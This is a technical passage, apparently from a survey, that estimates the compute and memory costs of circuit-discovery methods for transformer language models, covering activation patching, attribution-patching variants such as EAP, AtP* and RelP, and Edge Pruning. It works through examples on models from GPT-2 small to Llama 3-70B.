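For a search that tests every edge with a full pass, 49,000 GPU-hours is a lower bound, because it assumes that the GPUs spend all their time on the model's own arithmetic. The measured runs took 9 to 28 times as long as that assumption implies. Larger models should keep GPUs busier, since their matrix multiplications are larger, but patching also adds more computation relative to the forward pass. AutoCircuit's sums take about 2 × edges × vector width operations per token. In GPT-2 small that is 2 × 32,491 × 768 ≈ 50 million,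 about a fifth of the 234 million FLOPs in the forward pass. In Llama 3-70B it is 2 × 39.7 million × 8,192 ≈ 650 billion, more than four times the forward pass's 140 billion.

Shortcuts can also reduce the computation below this bound. Saving the earlier layers' outputs would cut the model's arithmetic to about a third, and a very sparse circuit would disconnect many nodes, so their incoming edges would need no tests. If both shortcuts combined reduced the work tenfold with no overhead, finding one circuit at one threshold would still take about 4,900 GPU-hours. More GPUs would speed up the search only up to a point, because the tests must run one after another. If each pass took 10 milliseconds, 39.7 million consecutive passes would take 4.6 days, however many GPUs shared the prompts.

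### Testing nodes instead of edges

Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that running one pass per patch is manageable for coarse units, such as the whole residual stream at one token, but quickly becomes impractical for pairs of heads or single neurons. The simplest way to reduce the computation is therefore to test nodes instead of connections. In the table, this reduces the search of the 70B model from 49,000 GPU-hours to 6.5.

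A researcher could then test only the edges between the nodes that survive. If 5% of Llama 3-70B's nodes survived, about 0.05² × 39.7 million ≈ 99,000 edges would connect them, and testing those would take another 123 GPU-hours. This second stage helps because, as Miller and colleagues note, two nodes can both be important while the edge between them is not. However, patching a node in the first stage corrupts all its outgoing edges together, so if a head raises the score through one edge and lowers it through another, the effects may cancel. The search would then discard the head, and the second stage would never test its edges.

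Using finer nodes quickly cancels the saving. Conmy and colleagues did not separate token positions in one of their tasks, even on a four-layer model, because the prompts were long and doing so would have made the search much slower. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B. Testing each one on a single prompt pair would take 2.7 billion passes of 2 × 70 billion × 1,024 FLOPs each, or about 269,000 GPU-hours in total.

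Testing every node on every prompt pair is wasteful when there are many pairs. Kramár and colleagues describe a search that patches each node on one pair, ranks the nodes by their average effect so far, and tests only the top few on every pair. It then tests the remaining nodes on another pair. This finds the important nodes sooner, as long as their effects appear on many prompts.

### Patching blocks of nodes

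Reducing the computation further requires patching several nodes in the same pass. Kramár and colleagues tested a method they call Blocks, which assigns nodes at random to groups of fixed size and patches each group as a whole. It then tests nodes individually, starting with the groups that had the largest effects.

Larger groups reduce the number of passes in the first stage but increase it in the second. With N nodes in groups of B, the first stage takes N/B passes. If k important nodes all fall in different groups, testing the nodes in those groups individually takes another k × B passes. The total is smallest when B = √(N/k), where it equals 2√(Nk). For 1,000 important neurons among Chinchilla's 2.7 billion, the best group size is about 1,640, and the search takes 3.3 million passes, or 327 GPU-hours instead of 269,000. This assumes that the groups containing important neurons always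 rank first.

A hierarchical version starts with large groups and repeatedly splits those with the largest effects. If each group splits in two, it takes 32 splits to reach a single neuron among 2.7 billion. If every group's effect reliably showed whether it contained an important neuron, finding 1,000 neurons would take at most 2 × 32 × 1,000 = 64,000 passes, or about 6 GPU-hours. The effects of the largest groups are very unlikely to be that reliable, because each of those groups would contain half the neurons in the model.

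### Averaging over random subsets

Subset sampling avoids fixed groups. Each pass patches a new random subset, which includes every node independently with probability p. The estimated effect of node n is

average effect of the subsets that contain n − average effect of the subsets that do not

Every pass therefore adds information about every node. Each pass can also use a new prompt pair, so the number of passes doesn't have to grow in proportion to the dataset, as it does with Blocks. Kramár and colleagues recommend Blocks for a single prompt pair, because its results are easy to understand, and subset sampling for many pairs. In their tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, both methods needed fewer passes than patching nodes individually, but more than gradient-based methods such as AtP*. Researchers can also use the spread of the subset averages to put a statistical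 bound on the largest effect that a faster method may have missed.

Both Blocks and subset sampling rely on approximate additivity, the assumption that the effect of patching a group is about equal to the sum of the effects of patching each member separately. The table gives invented changes in logit difference for two heads, A and B.

| Relationship between the heads | Patch A | Patch B | Patch both | Sum of separate effects |
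|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Each can replace the other | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Both needed | −3 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Opposed | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Additivity fails in the second and third rows. GPT-2 small's name movers and their backup heads resemble the second row. The third row also shows that large groups are risky, because once a patch has destroyed the behaviour, corrupting more nodes has little further effect, and the group's total is a poor guide to the effects of its members. In the last row the heads are additive, but Blocks can still miss them. If A and B fall into the same group, its total is zero and the search may never test them separately. Subset sampling handles this case better because many subsets contain only one of the two.

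Kramár and colleagues calculate the error in subset sampling when nodes interact only in pairs. On average, the estimate for a node differs from its true effect by p times the sum of its interactions with all other nodes. For the heads that can replace each other, the interaction is −3, so with p = 0.01 the estimate for A is −0.03, close to its separate effect of zero. With p = 0.5 the estimate is −1.5, which is an error if the aim is to reproduce single patches, but correctly reflects that A matters when B is missing. In a large model, however, corrupting half of the nodes in every pass will usually destroy the behaviour, leaving hardly any difference between the averages to measure.

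## Estimating every edge from gradients

Activation patching changes one activation and reruns the model to measure the effect. Attribution patching estimates that effect from a gradient, and a single backward pass computes the gradients for every activation in the model. Nanda, who introduced the method, estimated the speedup for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. Patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes (48 layers × 25 heads × 100 positions). Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, which makes it about 30,000 times faster.

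### From patches to gradients

Let M be the score that measures the behaviour, such as the logit difference between "John" and "Mary". Suppose an activation has the value a on the clean prompt and a + δ on the corrupted one. Patching it changes the score by M(a + δ) − M(a). If δ is small, this change is approximately

δ · g

where g is the gradient of M at the clean value, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent. One forward pass on each prompt gives δ for every activation, and one backward pass through the clean run gives every g.

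The same idea works for edges. An edge from node j to node i adds one term to the sum that i reads. Changing that term by δ changes the whole sum by δ, whichever term it is, so all the edges into a node share the gradient at its input. The estimated effect of patching the edge is therefore

(corrupted output of j − clean output of j) · (gradient at the input of i)

The gradient must include only the influence that passes through node i, not the influence through other nodes that read the same residual stream. An attention head has three gradients, one each for its query, key and value. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) turned this estimate into a search method called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP averages the absolute score of each edge over the prompt pairs, ranks the edges and keeps the top k.

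In a small example, the residual stream has two entries. On the clean prompt, a receiving node gets the input (3, 2) and multiplies the two entries. Their product is the logit difference, so M = 6. Raising the first entry by one adds 2 to M, and raising the second by one adds 3, so the gradient is (2, 3). Two heads, A and B, write to this input.

| Sender | Change in its output | Estimated effect | True effect |
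|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, −0.5) | −1 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −3.5 | 2 × 1.5 − 6 = −3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 × 3 − 6 = 3 |

The estimate for B is exact because B changes only one entry, and M is linear when only one entry changes. Head A changes both entries, so the estimate leaves out the product of the two changes, which is 0.5. A hundred more senders would need a hundred more dot products but no more passes through the model.

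### Where the quadratic cost returns

EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass however many edges the graph has, and its computation is usually described this way, as in *Beyond Patching* (2026). But EAP also computes a separate dot product for every edge at every token.

A graph with L layers and H heads per layer has about 1.5 × L² × H² edges. With a residual stream of width d, each dot product takes 2d FLOPs, so the total is 3 × L² × H² × d per token. A standard transformer has about 12 × L × d² parameters, so a forward pass takes 24 × L × d² FLOPs per token. Dividing the first by the second gives the cost of the dot products in forward passes:

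H² × L / (8d)

For GPT-2 small this is 144 × 12 / (8 × 768) ≈ 0.28, which is small. For Llama 3-8B, with a width of 4,096, it is 1. For a model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and a width of 8,192, it is 4,096 × 80 / (8 × 8,192) = 5, and Llama 3-70B's exact edge and parameter counts give 4.6. At that size the dot products take more computation than the three passes that supply their inputs.

This is still a tiny fraction of the compute needed to test each edge. If the backward pass skips the weight gradients, it takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so EAP on Llama 3-70B takes the equivalent of 3 + 4.6 = 7.6 forward passes. For 200 prompt pairs of 64 tokens on the same GPUs as before, EAP takes 7.6 × 4.48 ≈ 34 GPU-seconds, while patching every edge takes 49,000 GPU-hours. Measured gains are smaller on small models, where fixed overheads matter more. Wu and Barez needed about 18,000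 seconds to find one circuit in GPT-2 large with ACDC, and less than 10 seconds with EAP.

The compute needed to score nodes has no term quadratic in the number of nodes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats the bookkeeping in attribution patching as linear in the number of components, which is right when each component gets one score. For the 2.7 billion neuron nodes of Chinchilla 70B, attribution patching takes three passes of 1.43 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs each, or about one GPU-second instead of 269,000 GPU-hours.

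For edges between neurons, Kramár and colleagues point out that every token uses the same weights, so a program can multiply the weight matrices together once and then do one multiplication per edge and token. But the combined matrices are (L − 1) × neurons per layer / (4d) times as large as the MLP weights. In a model with L = 80 layers and four neurons per unit of width d, they are 79 times as large.

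### Memory for the separate outputs

To compute the dot products, the program must store each sender's output separately, which takes about 85 MB per token for Llama 3-70B. The program can subtract the clean outputs from the stored corrupted ones as it computes them, so it needs only one array of this size. A 64-token prompt then takes 5.5 GB, and a batch of 32 such prompts takes 174 GB, more than the model's weights.

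Keeping all the gradients would take another 253 MB per token, about three times as much memory as the stored changes, because the model has 3 × 64 × 80 + 80 + 1 = 15,441 separate inputs. EAP can avoid this because the backward pass works through the layers from last to first. At each layer, the program can multiply that layer's gradients by the stored changes, add the results to the edge scores and discard the gradients. The scores take only 159 MB at 4 bytes per edge.

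Researchers have met memory limits on far smaller models. Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, used EAP to study how GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large choose a continuation after connectives such as "so" and "but". They ran the medium model on 48 GB GPUs and the large one, which has 774 million parameters, on 80 GB GPUs. On both they processed one prompt pair at a time, because of the memory the method needs. (A circuit from 32 pairs took about a minute on the medium model.)

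The separate outputs are too small to account for this. GPT-2 large has 36 layers, 20 heads per layer and a width of 1,280, so in 32-bit arithmetic they take 757 × 1,280 × 4 bytes ≈ 3.9 MB per token, or about 0.4 GB for a 100-token prompt. The software, AutoCircuit, probably used most of the memory to store intermediate results for the backward pass. A program that processed each layer's gradients as they were computed should therefore be able to handle much larger models on the same hardware.

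### When the tangent is a poor guide

EAP fails when the score is the KL divergence from the full model's output, which ACDC usually uses. On the unpatched clean run, this divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient is zero and EAP would estimate every edge's effect as zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task-specific scores such as the logit difference.

Even with a suitable score, individual estimates can be far off. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the measured effects of patching in a four-layer model completing Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were, on average, about twice as large. EAP still recovered known circuits well, perhaps because a ranking can stay accurate despite large errors in individual scores.

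Nanda found that the estimates are decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. One reason is layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's input by dividing the vector by its length, so the result can't grow without limit as the tangent does. Nanda suggested treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. For a simplified rescaling step, Kramár and colleagues found that this removes the error when the clean and corrupted vectors have the same length but point in quite different directions, but usually makes the estimate worse when the change is small compared with the whole stream, as it is for single heads and neurons.

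Most of the error comes from further downstream, according to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ

H, the Hessian, measures how the gradient changes as the activation changes. In the example above, the second term for head A is 0.5, which corrects the estimate from −3.5 to −3. For MLP neurons in three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than those of the uncorrected estimates.

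Zhang and Wang compute the second term with an extra backward pass, which brings the total compute to about three times that of a single backward pass. Splitting δ into K smaller steps reduces the remaining error roughly in proportion to 1/K². With five steps, the correction cut the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1-8B. But the formula corrects one component at a time, and patching that component directly gives the exact effect in a single forward pass. The correction therefore saves compute only where one calculation can be used for many components.

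### Averaging gradients along a path

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) replaces the gradient at the clean prompt with an average of gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the method as computing the gradient at m points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs, then multiplying the average by the change in activation. The points are blends of the two prompts' token vectors, and most don't correspond to real text.

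In the example, head A moves the receiver's input from (3, 2) to (2, 1.5). The gradient is (2, 3) at the start, which gives an estimate of −3.5, and (1.5, 2) at the end, which gives −2.5. Their average is −3, the true effect. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes that averaging also solves the zero-gradient problem, since the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the clean prompt but generally not at the points in between.

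Each of the m points needs its own forward and backward pass. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced the method, used five points. On Llama 3-70B, that takes two forward passes for the changes in activation and five forward and backward passes for the gradients, which is about as much compute as 12 forward passes. Computing the dot products at every point adds the equivalent of 5 × 4.6 = 23 more. Averaging the gradients first reduces this to 4.6, but the program then has to store all 15,441 gradients, which take up 253 MB per token.

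Gradually moving the whole input from one prompt to the other changes every activation together, whereas a patch changes one edge and leaves the rest of the model on the clean prompt. The average gradient therefore describes a different experiment from the patch it is meant to approximate. This may be why *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that EAP-IG's scores do not closely match measured patching effects, even though its circuits are faithful. Moving one activation at a time would be closer to patching but would need m passes for each component. That is presumably why Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with at least 8 billion parameters.

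### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining predictions. That technique divides the output score among the inputs of each layer in turn, using rules meant to keep the total constant.

For most parts of a transformer, RelP's rules treat some factor as a constant during the backward pass, such as the divisor in layer normalisation. Many MLP activation functions multiply their input x by a factor that depends on x, and RelP holds that factor constant too. Where a model multiplies two signals together, as gated MLPs do, RelP halves the gradient. Implementing the rules requires small code changes that differ between model families.

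The example shows why halving can help. Suppose a corruption sets both entries of the receiver's input to zero. The logit difference falls by 6, but the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, because it counts the product once for each factor. Halving this gives the correct value, 6. But for head A's smaller change, halving turns the estimate of −3.5 into −1.75, which is further from the true value of −3. The rule therefore works better for large changes than for small ones.

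Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs. The table lists each method's correlation with the measured effects, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
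| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP improves nearly every figure without requiring extra passes, and the gain for MLP outputs in GPT-2 is very large. But its correlations are much lower on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the study. The model family alone doesn't explain this, since RelP reached at least 0.92 on all three measures in Qwen2-0.5B. The study includes only one model as large as Qwen2-7B, so it is hard to tell whether the drop comes from scale. A correlation of 0.62 explains less than 40% of the variance. Researchers who want to use RelP on a 70-billion-parameter model would do well to check a sample of its scores by patching.

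### AtP* and saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for important nodes that attribution patching (AtP) wrongly scores near zero. They found two common causes, and their method, AtP*, includes a fix for each.

The first cause is saturated attention. A head uses the softmax function to turn its query–key match scores into weights that add up to 1. When one token has nearly all the weight, a slight change in its score barely changes the weight, so the gradient is tiny, but a large change may still move the attention elsewhere. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.99 and corrupting its key lowers its score by 6. The weight falls to about 0.20, a change of −0.79. The gradient at the clean value is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the tangent predicts a change of only −0.06, which is 13 times too small.

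The remedy, called the QK fix, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what happens after them. For queries, the program combines each corrupted query with the clean keys, which takes about as much computation as the model's ordinary attention. Keys are harder, because patching one key affects the weights of every later query. Doing this separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But changing one key's score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another, so all the new weights can be calculated from a single number for each query–key pair. The time then grows only with the square of the prompt length, as in ordinary attention. For all queries and keys together, the fix takes less computation than two forward passes.

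On a task where Pythia-12B names the country a city is in, attribution patching missed many important queries and keys, and the QK fix recovered most of them. This is consistent with Zhang and Wang's finding that local corrections fail, because they tested a correction based on the curvature of individual neurons, whereas the QK fix recomputes the attention weights exactly.

### Cancellation and GradDrop

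The second cause is cancellation. A node can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, so the total is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −4.95, and the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

GradDrop disrupts the cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer. It then adds up the absolute estimates and divides by L − 1, because blocking the node's own layer always gives zero. In a 12-layer model where the indirect effect runs through a single layer, blocking that layer gives 5, blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.05. The result is (5 + 0 + 10 × 0.05) / 11 = 0.5, which matches the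 true total only by chance. GradDrop is meant to move nodes whose effects cancel up the ranking, and it will often misjudge the size of those effects.

For a model with L layers, GradDrop takes L backward passes for each prompt pair, all from the same forward pass. Reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 passes, or 40.5 for an 80-layer model. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the estimates for the most badly underestimated neurons. Averaging over many prompts reduces the need for it, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend the QK fix alone for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for neurons.

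### Verifying the highest scores

Since the estimates can be wrong, Kramár and colleagues use them to decide the order in which to test nodes. They patch the nodes one at a time, starting with the highest estimate, which takes one forward pass per node and prompt pair. This step, called verification, identifies nodes whose estimates are too high. A node whose estimate is much too low isn't found until the search reaches it, which may take a very long time.

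They therefore measured each method by the total number of forward passes it needed to find and verify the K nodes with the largest true effects. A perfect ranking would take K passes. They ran the tests on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. The nodes were the query, key, value and output of each attention head at each token in some tests, and each MLP neuron at each token in others.

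The potential saving follows from the number of nodes. Pythia-12B has 36 layers with 40 heads and 20,480 neurons each.

| Prompt | Nodes | Passes to patch every node |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, 15 tokens | 4 × 40 × 36 × 15 attention nodes | 86,400 |
| Country of a city, 7 tokens | 20,480 × 36 × 7 neurons | 5.2 million |

With a perfect ranking, finding the top 1,000 nodes would take 1,000 passes for verification, about three for attribution patching, fewer than two for the QK fix, and at most 36 backward passes for GradDrop. The total is a little over 1,040, so nearly all the computation goes into verification. Real rankings have errors, and reaching nodes ranked too low takes extra passes. Even so, attribution patching beat Blocks and subset sampling, and AtP* improved on it. A few badly ranked nodes caused most of the extra passes, and finding only 90% of the top nodes took far fewer.

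The advantage shrank only slightly on a pair of unrelated text fragments, where the corruption changed almost everything. However, AtP* did notably worse on IOI when the experiment inserted clean activations into the corrupted run, and Kramár and colleagues could not explain why. Nanda's original version and Miao and Kan's study both use that direction.

### Bounding the effects that the search missed

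Verification can't rule out an important node further down the list. Kramár and colleagues estimate how large its effect could be by running subset sampling on the remaining nodes, which gives two averages for each node, one with it patched and one without. They then ask whether these are compatible with a true effect of size θ or more, using Welch's t-test, a standard test for the difference between two averages:

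t = (θ − |difference between the averages|) / standard error of the difference

A large t means an effect as big as θ is unlikely. The bound for the whole model is the smallest θ that the test can rule out for every remaining node.

Suppose the search makes 10,000 passes and each subset includes a given node with probability 0.01. The node then appears in about 100 subsets. If the effects of the subsets have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.2 / √100 = 0.02. If the measured difference is 0.02, the test can rule out effects above 0.02 + 2.36 × 0.02 ≈ 0.067 at 99% confidence. Halving the standard error would take four times as many passes.

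With many prompt pairs, this check takes much less compute than verification, because each pass can use a new pair, whereas verifying 1,024 nodes takes 1,024 passes for every pair. But the bound relies on approximate additivity, so the check may miss both heads when either can replace the other. The bound also assumes that the measurements are roughly normally distributed, which Kramár and colleagues found was usually true.

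### What the corrections cost for edges

The QK fix takes much more computation for edges than for nodes. Each sender changes a query or key by a different amount, so the program has to recompute the attention weights for every edge. In Kramár and colleagues' formulas, this multiplies the dot-product computation for edges into queries and keys by (T + 1)/2 for short prompts, where T is the number of tokens. Edges into values need the same computation as before. Since queries and keys receive about two thirds of the edges, total dot-product computation rises by a factor of (T + 2)/3, or 22 for a 64-token prompt. On Llama 3-70B, the dot products then take about 102 forward passes instead of 4.6.

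GradDrop would multiply this again, by up to 40.5. Kramár and colleagues leave it out of their recommended method for edges because scoring a node's outgoing edges separately already reveals effects that cancel each other out.

The table compares the compute needed for Llama 3-70B on 200 prompt pairs of 64 tokens. As before, each forward pass over the prompts takes 4.48 GPU-seconds, and the GPUs run the dot products as efficiently as they run the model.

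| Procedure | Forward passes | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3 + 4.6 | 34 seconds |
| EAP-IG with five points, averaging gradients first | 12 + 4.6 | 74 seconds |
| EAP-IG with five points, dot products at each point | 12 + 23 | 157 seconds |
| EAP with the QK fix | 3 + 102 | 8 minutes |
| Verifying the top 10,000 edges | 10,000 | 12.4 hours |
| Testing every edge | 39.7 million | 49,000 hours |

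Even the slowest estimate here takes about 1% as long as verifying 10,000 edges, so a better ranking can easily save more time than it takes to compute. If the QK fix let a researcher verify 9,800 edges instead of 10,000, it would save about 15 minutes of verification and add less than 8 minutes of scoring.

For the second stage, Syed and colleagues instead suggest running ACDC on the edges that EAP keeps. In their documentation task, the combination matched the known circuit better than EAP alone. On Llama 3-70B, running ACDC on 10,000 edges would also take at most 12.4 GPU-hours per threshold. When ACDC drops an edge, it leaves that edge corrupted during later tests, so it can detect some interactions that one-by-one verification misses. However, it never tests the edges that EAP discarded.

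## Learning which edges to keep

ACDC and EAP both evaluate edges one at a time. Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning, which gives every edge an adjustable strength and trains all the strengths together, so that each can adapt to the others. They used it to find two circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. Each circuit took about 1,120 GPU-hours.

### One mask per edge

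The model's own weights stay frozen. Each edge from node j to node i gets a mask zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1, and node i receives

sum over earlier nodes j of [zⱼᵢ × (current output of j) + (1 − zⱼᵢ) × (corrupted output of j)]

A mask of 1 keeps the edge, and a mask of 0 replaces its value with the one from the corrupted run. If one entry of a head's output is 3 in the current run and 1 in the corrupted run, a mask of 0.8 passes on 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. Because the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, a program can compute how a slight change in it would affect the output. At each training step, the program measures the KL divergence between the masked model's output and the full model's, then adjusts every mask slightly to reduce it.

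The gradient for the mask on the edge from j to i equals the dot product of the change in j's output with the gradient at i's input, which is EAP's score with the sign reversed. Edge Pruning therefore amounts to recomputing EAP's scores thousands of times as more and more of the model's edges are corrupted.

This helps when edges interact. If either of two heads can produce the answer "John" without the other, EAP scores both near zero. In Edge Pruning, once the first head's mask has fallen, the output depends on the second head, so the second head's gradient grows and keeps its mask high. As with ACDC, the final circuit will still usually contain only one of the two, because keeping both adds edges and barely improves the output.

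### Pushing the masks to 0 or 1

Left to itself, training would keep every mask at 1, where the masked model matches the full one exactly. It might also settle on values such as 0.3, and rounding those to 0 at the end would change the model's behaviour. Edge Pruning deals with the second problem by adding noise. For each edge, the program trains a number a and draws a random number u between 0 and 1 at every step. With σ for the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the mask is

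z = 1.2 × σ(⅔ × log(u / (1 − u)) + a) − 0.1, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

This is the hard-concrete distribution. It stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then cuts off the ends, so many draws are exactly 0 or exactly 1. The mask is exactly 0 in about 3% of draws when a = 0 and in 98% when a = −5. The model therefore trains with edges fully removed, and the optimizer can still adjust a because the probability of removal changes smoothly with it.

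To make the circuit small, Bhaskar and colleagues add a Lagrangian term to the loss:

λ₁ × (t − s) + λ₂ × (t − s)²

Here s is the current sparsity, the fraction of edges removed, and t is the target. Training updates the masks to reduce the loss and the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ to increase it, so the penalty grows while the circuit has too many edges. The target rises from 0 during training. In the CodeLlama runs it ended at 1.2, even though sparsity cannot exceed 1, because runs tend to settle slightly below their target.

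Edge masks alone often left too many edges, so the method also gives each node a mask, which multiplies the masks of all its outgoing edges. In CodeLlama-13B, a head in the first layer has 39 × 121 + 2 = 4,721 outgoing edges, and one node mask can remove them all. After training, the method rounds the masks, using a cut-off that makes the share of edges kept equal to the average mask value. A researcher can also set the number of edges directly.

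Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers built by Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into models with known circuits. It recovered both circuits exactly. Recovering one of them required careful tuning, because the pressure towards sparsity easily became too weak or too strong.

### Why the outputs have to stay separate

With edge masks, the heads in a layer can no longer share one running sum of earlier outputs. If one head has masks of 1 and 0 for two earlier outputs, and another has masks of 0 and 1, they need different sums, and neither sum can be recovered from the total. The program has to keep a list of all earlier outputs and compute a separate weighted sum for each component's input. Bhaskar and colleagues call this list a disentangled residual stream.

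CodeLlama-13B has 1,641 outputs (1,600 heads, 40 MLPs and the embedding), each with 5,120 numbers. Storing them takes 1,641 × 5,120 × 2 bytes ≈ 17 MB per token, compared with 10 KB for the ordinary residual stream. A 72-token prompt takes 1.2 GB, and its corrupted version takes another 1.2 GB.

Training can take several times as much memory. To reduce memory use, the CodeLlama runs used gradient checkpointing, which stores each layer's input and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. A layer's input is normally one vector per token, but here it is the whole list of vectors so far. If the program makes a new copy of the list at each of the 40 layers, the copies contain about 32,000 vectors per token. These take up 32,000 × 5,120 × 2 bytes ≈ 330 MB per token, or 24 GB for the prompt.

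The mixing also takes computation. Forming the sums for every input takes about 2 × 3.87 million × 5,120 ≈ 40 billion FLOPs per token, or 1.5 times the forward pass's 26 billion. One training step does this four times, once in the masked forward pass, once in the recomputation and twice in the backward pass (for the gradients of the masks and of the outputs), which takes as much computation as 6 forward passes. The step also needs about five passes through the model itself (the full model on each prompt, the masked model, the recomputation and the backward pass), for a total of 11.

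EAP takes about 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 forward passes for each prompt pair and processes each pair once, so scoring 200 pairs takes about 900 passes. Training masks for 6,000 steps takes 6,000 × 11 = 66,000 passes, even with one pair per step.

### The cost of the CodeLlama-13B runs

Each run used 600 GB of CPU memory and 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours, or about 1,120 GPU-hours. Training took 6,000 steps with a batch size of 1 and prompts of at most 64 or 72 tokens, depending on the prompt style.

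That works out at 21 seconds per step. Eleven passes over a 72-token prompt take 11 × 26 billion × 72 ≈ 2 × 10¹³ FLOPs, which a GPU delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second would finish in 0.05 seconds. Even if each of the 32 GPUs processed its own prompt, the step took about 400 times as long as its arithmetic required. Much of the extra time was probably spent moving data, because each GPU held only a share of the weights and had to fetch the others for every layer, and the long lists of outputs take time to read and write. More efficient software could presumably greatly reduce the 1,120 GPU-hours.

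Edge Pruning scales better than ACDC because the number of training steps doesn't have to grow with the number of edges. CodeLlama-13B has 119 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, but Bhaskar and colleagues only doubled the number of steps, from 3,000 to 6,000. Edge Pruning used 1,120 GPU-hours on CodeLlama-13B. ACDC would need at least 896, and roughly 8,000 to 25,000 if its software were as inefficient as in the measured runs on small models.

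The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for Llama 3-70B. Mixing takes 4.6 forward passes each time, compared with 1.5 in CodeLlama-13B, so a step takes about 5 + 4 × 4.6 ≈ 23 passes. Each pass takes 5.4 times as much computation, so a step takes about 11 times as much as in CodeLlama-13B. With the same number of steps and equally inefficient software, finding one circuit would take about 1,120 × 11 ≈ 12,000 GPU-hours. The stored outputs of a 72-token prompt and its corrupted version would take 2 × 72 × 85 MB ≈ 12 GB, but fresh copies of the clean list at all 80 layers would take about 240 GB in total, so memory use in a model of this size depends more on how the program stores the list than on the list's length.

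### Two ways of asking the same question

Bhaskar and colleagues used the method to test whether a model solves a task the same way when prompted with an instruction as when prompted with examples. The task was evaluating Boolean expressions, such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", which is false. They generated 3,840 expressions for training, 767 for validation and 3,070 for testing, each with three to six literals (uses of "True" or "False"). They prompted the instruction-tuned CodeLlama-13B either with an instruction to evaluate the expression as true or false, or with three solved expressions before the new one.

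They trained one circuit for each style and tested both circuits on both styles. They also tested the edges common to both circuits. Agreement is the share of expressions on which a circuit gives the same answer as the full model.

| | Edges | Accuracy: instruction | Accuracy: examples | Agreement: instruction | Agreement: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
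| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Shared edges | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

Each circuit uses less than 0.04% of the model's edges and comes within three percentage points of the model's accuracy on its own style of prompt. But the accuracies make the match look closer than it is. The instruction circuit gives a different answer from the model on 10% of expressions. If both always answer true or false, the circuit is wrong on about 6.4% of expressions that the model gets right, and right on about 3.6% that the model gets wrong. Part of the circuit's 79.25% accuracy therefore comes from expressions where it doesn't reproduce the model's answer.

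The 653 shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit. Two random sets of 1,041 and 1,464 edges would share 1,041 × 1,464 / 3,872,820 ≈ 0.4 edges on average. Since the shared edges also perform well above chance, Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that one mechanism explains much of the performance in both settings. But they think the full explanation needs more components, because each circuit does worse on the other style of prompt.

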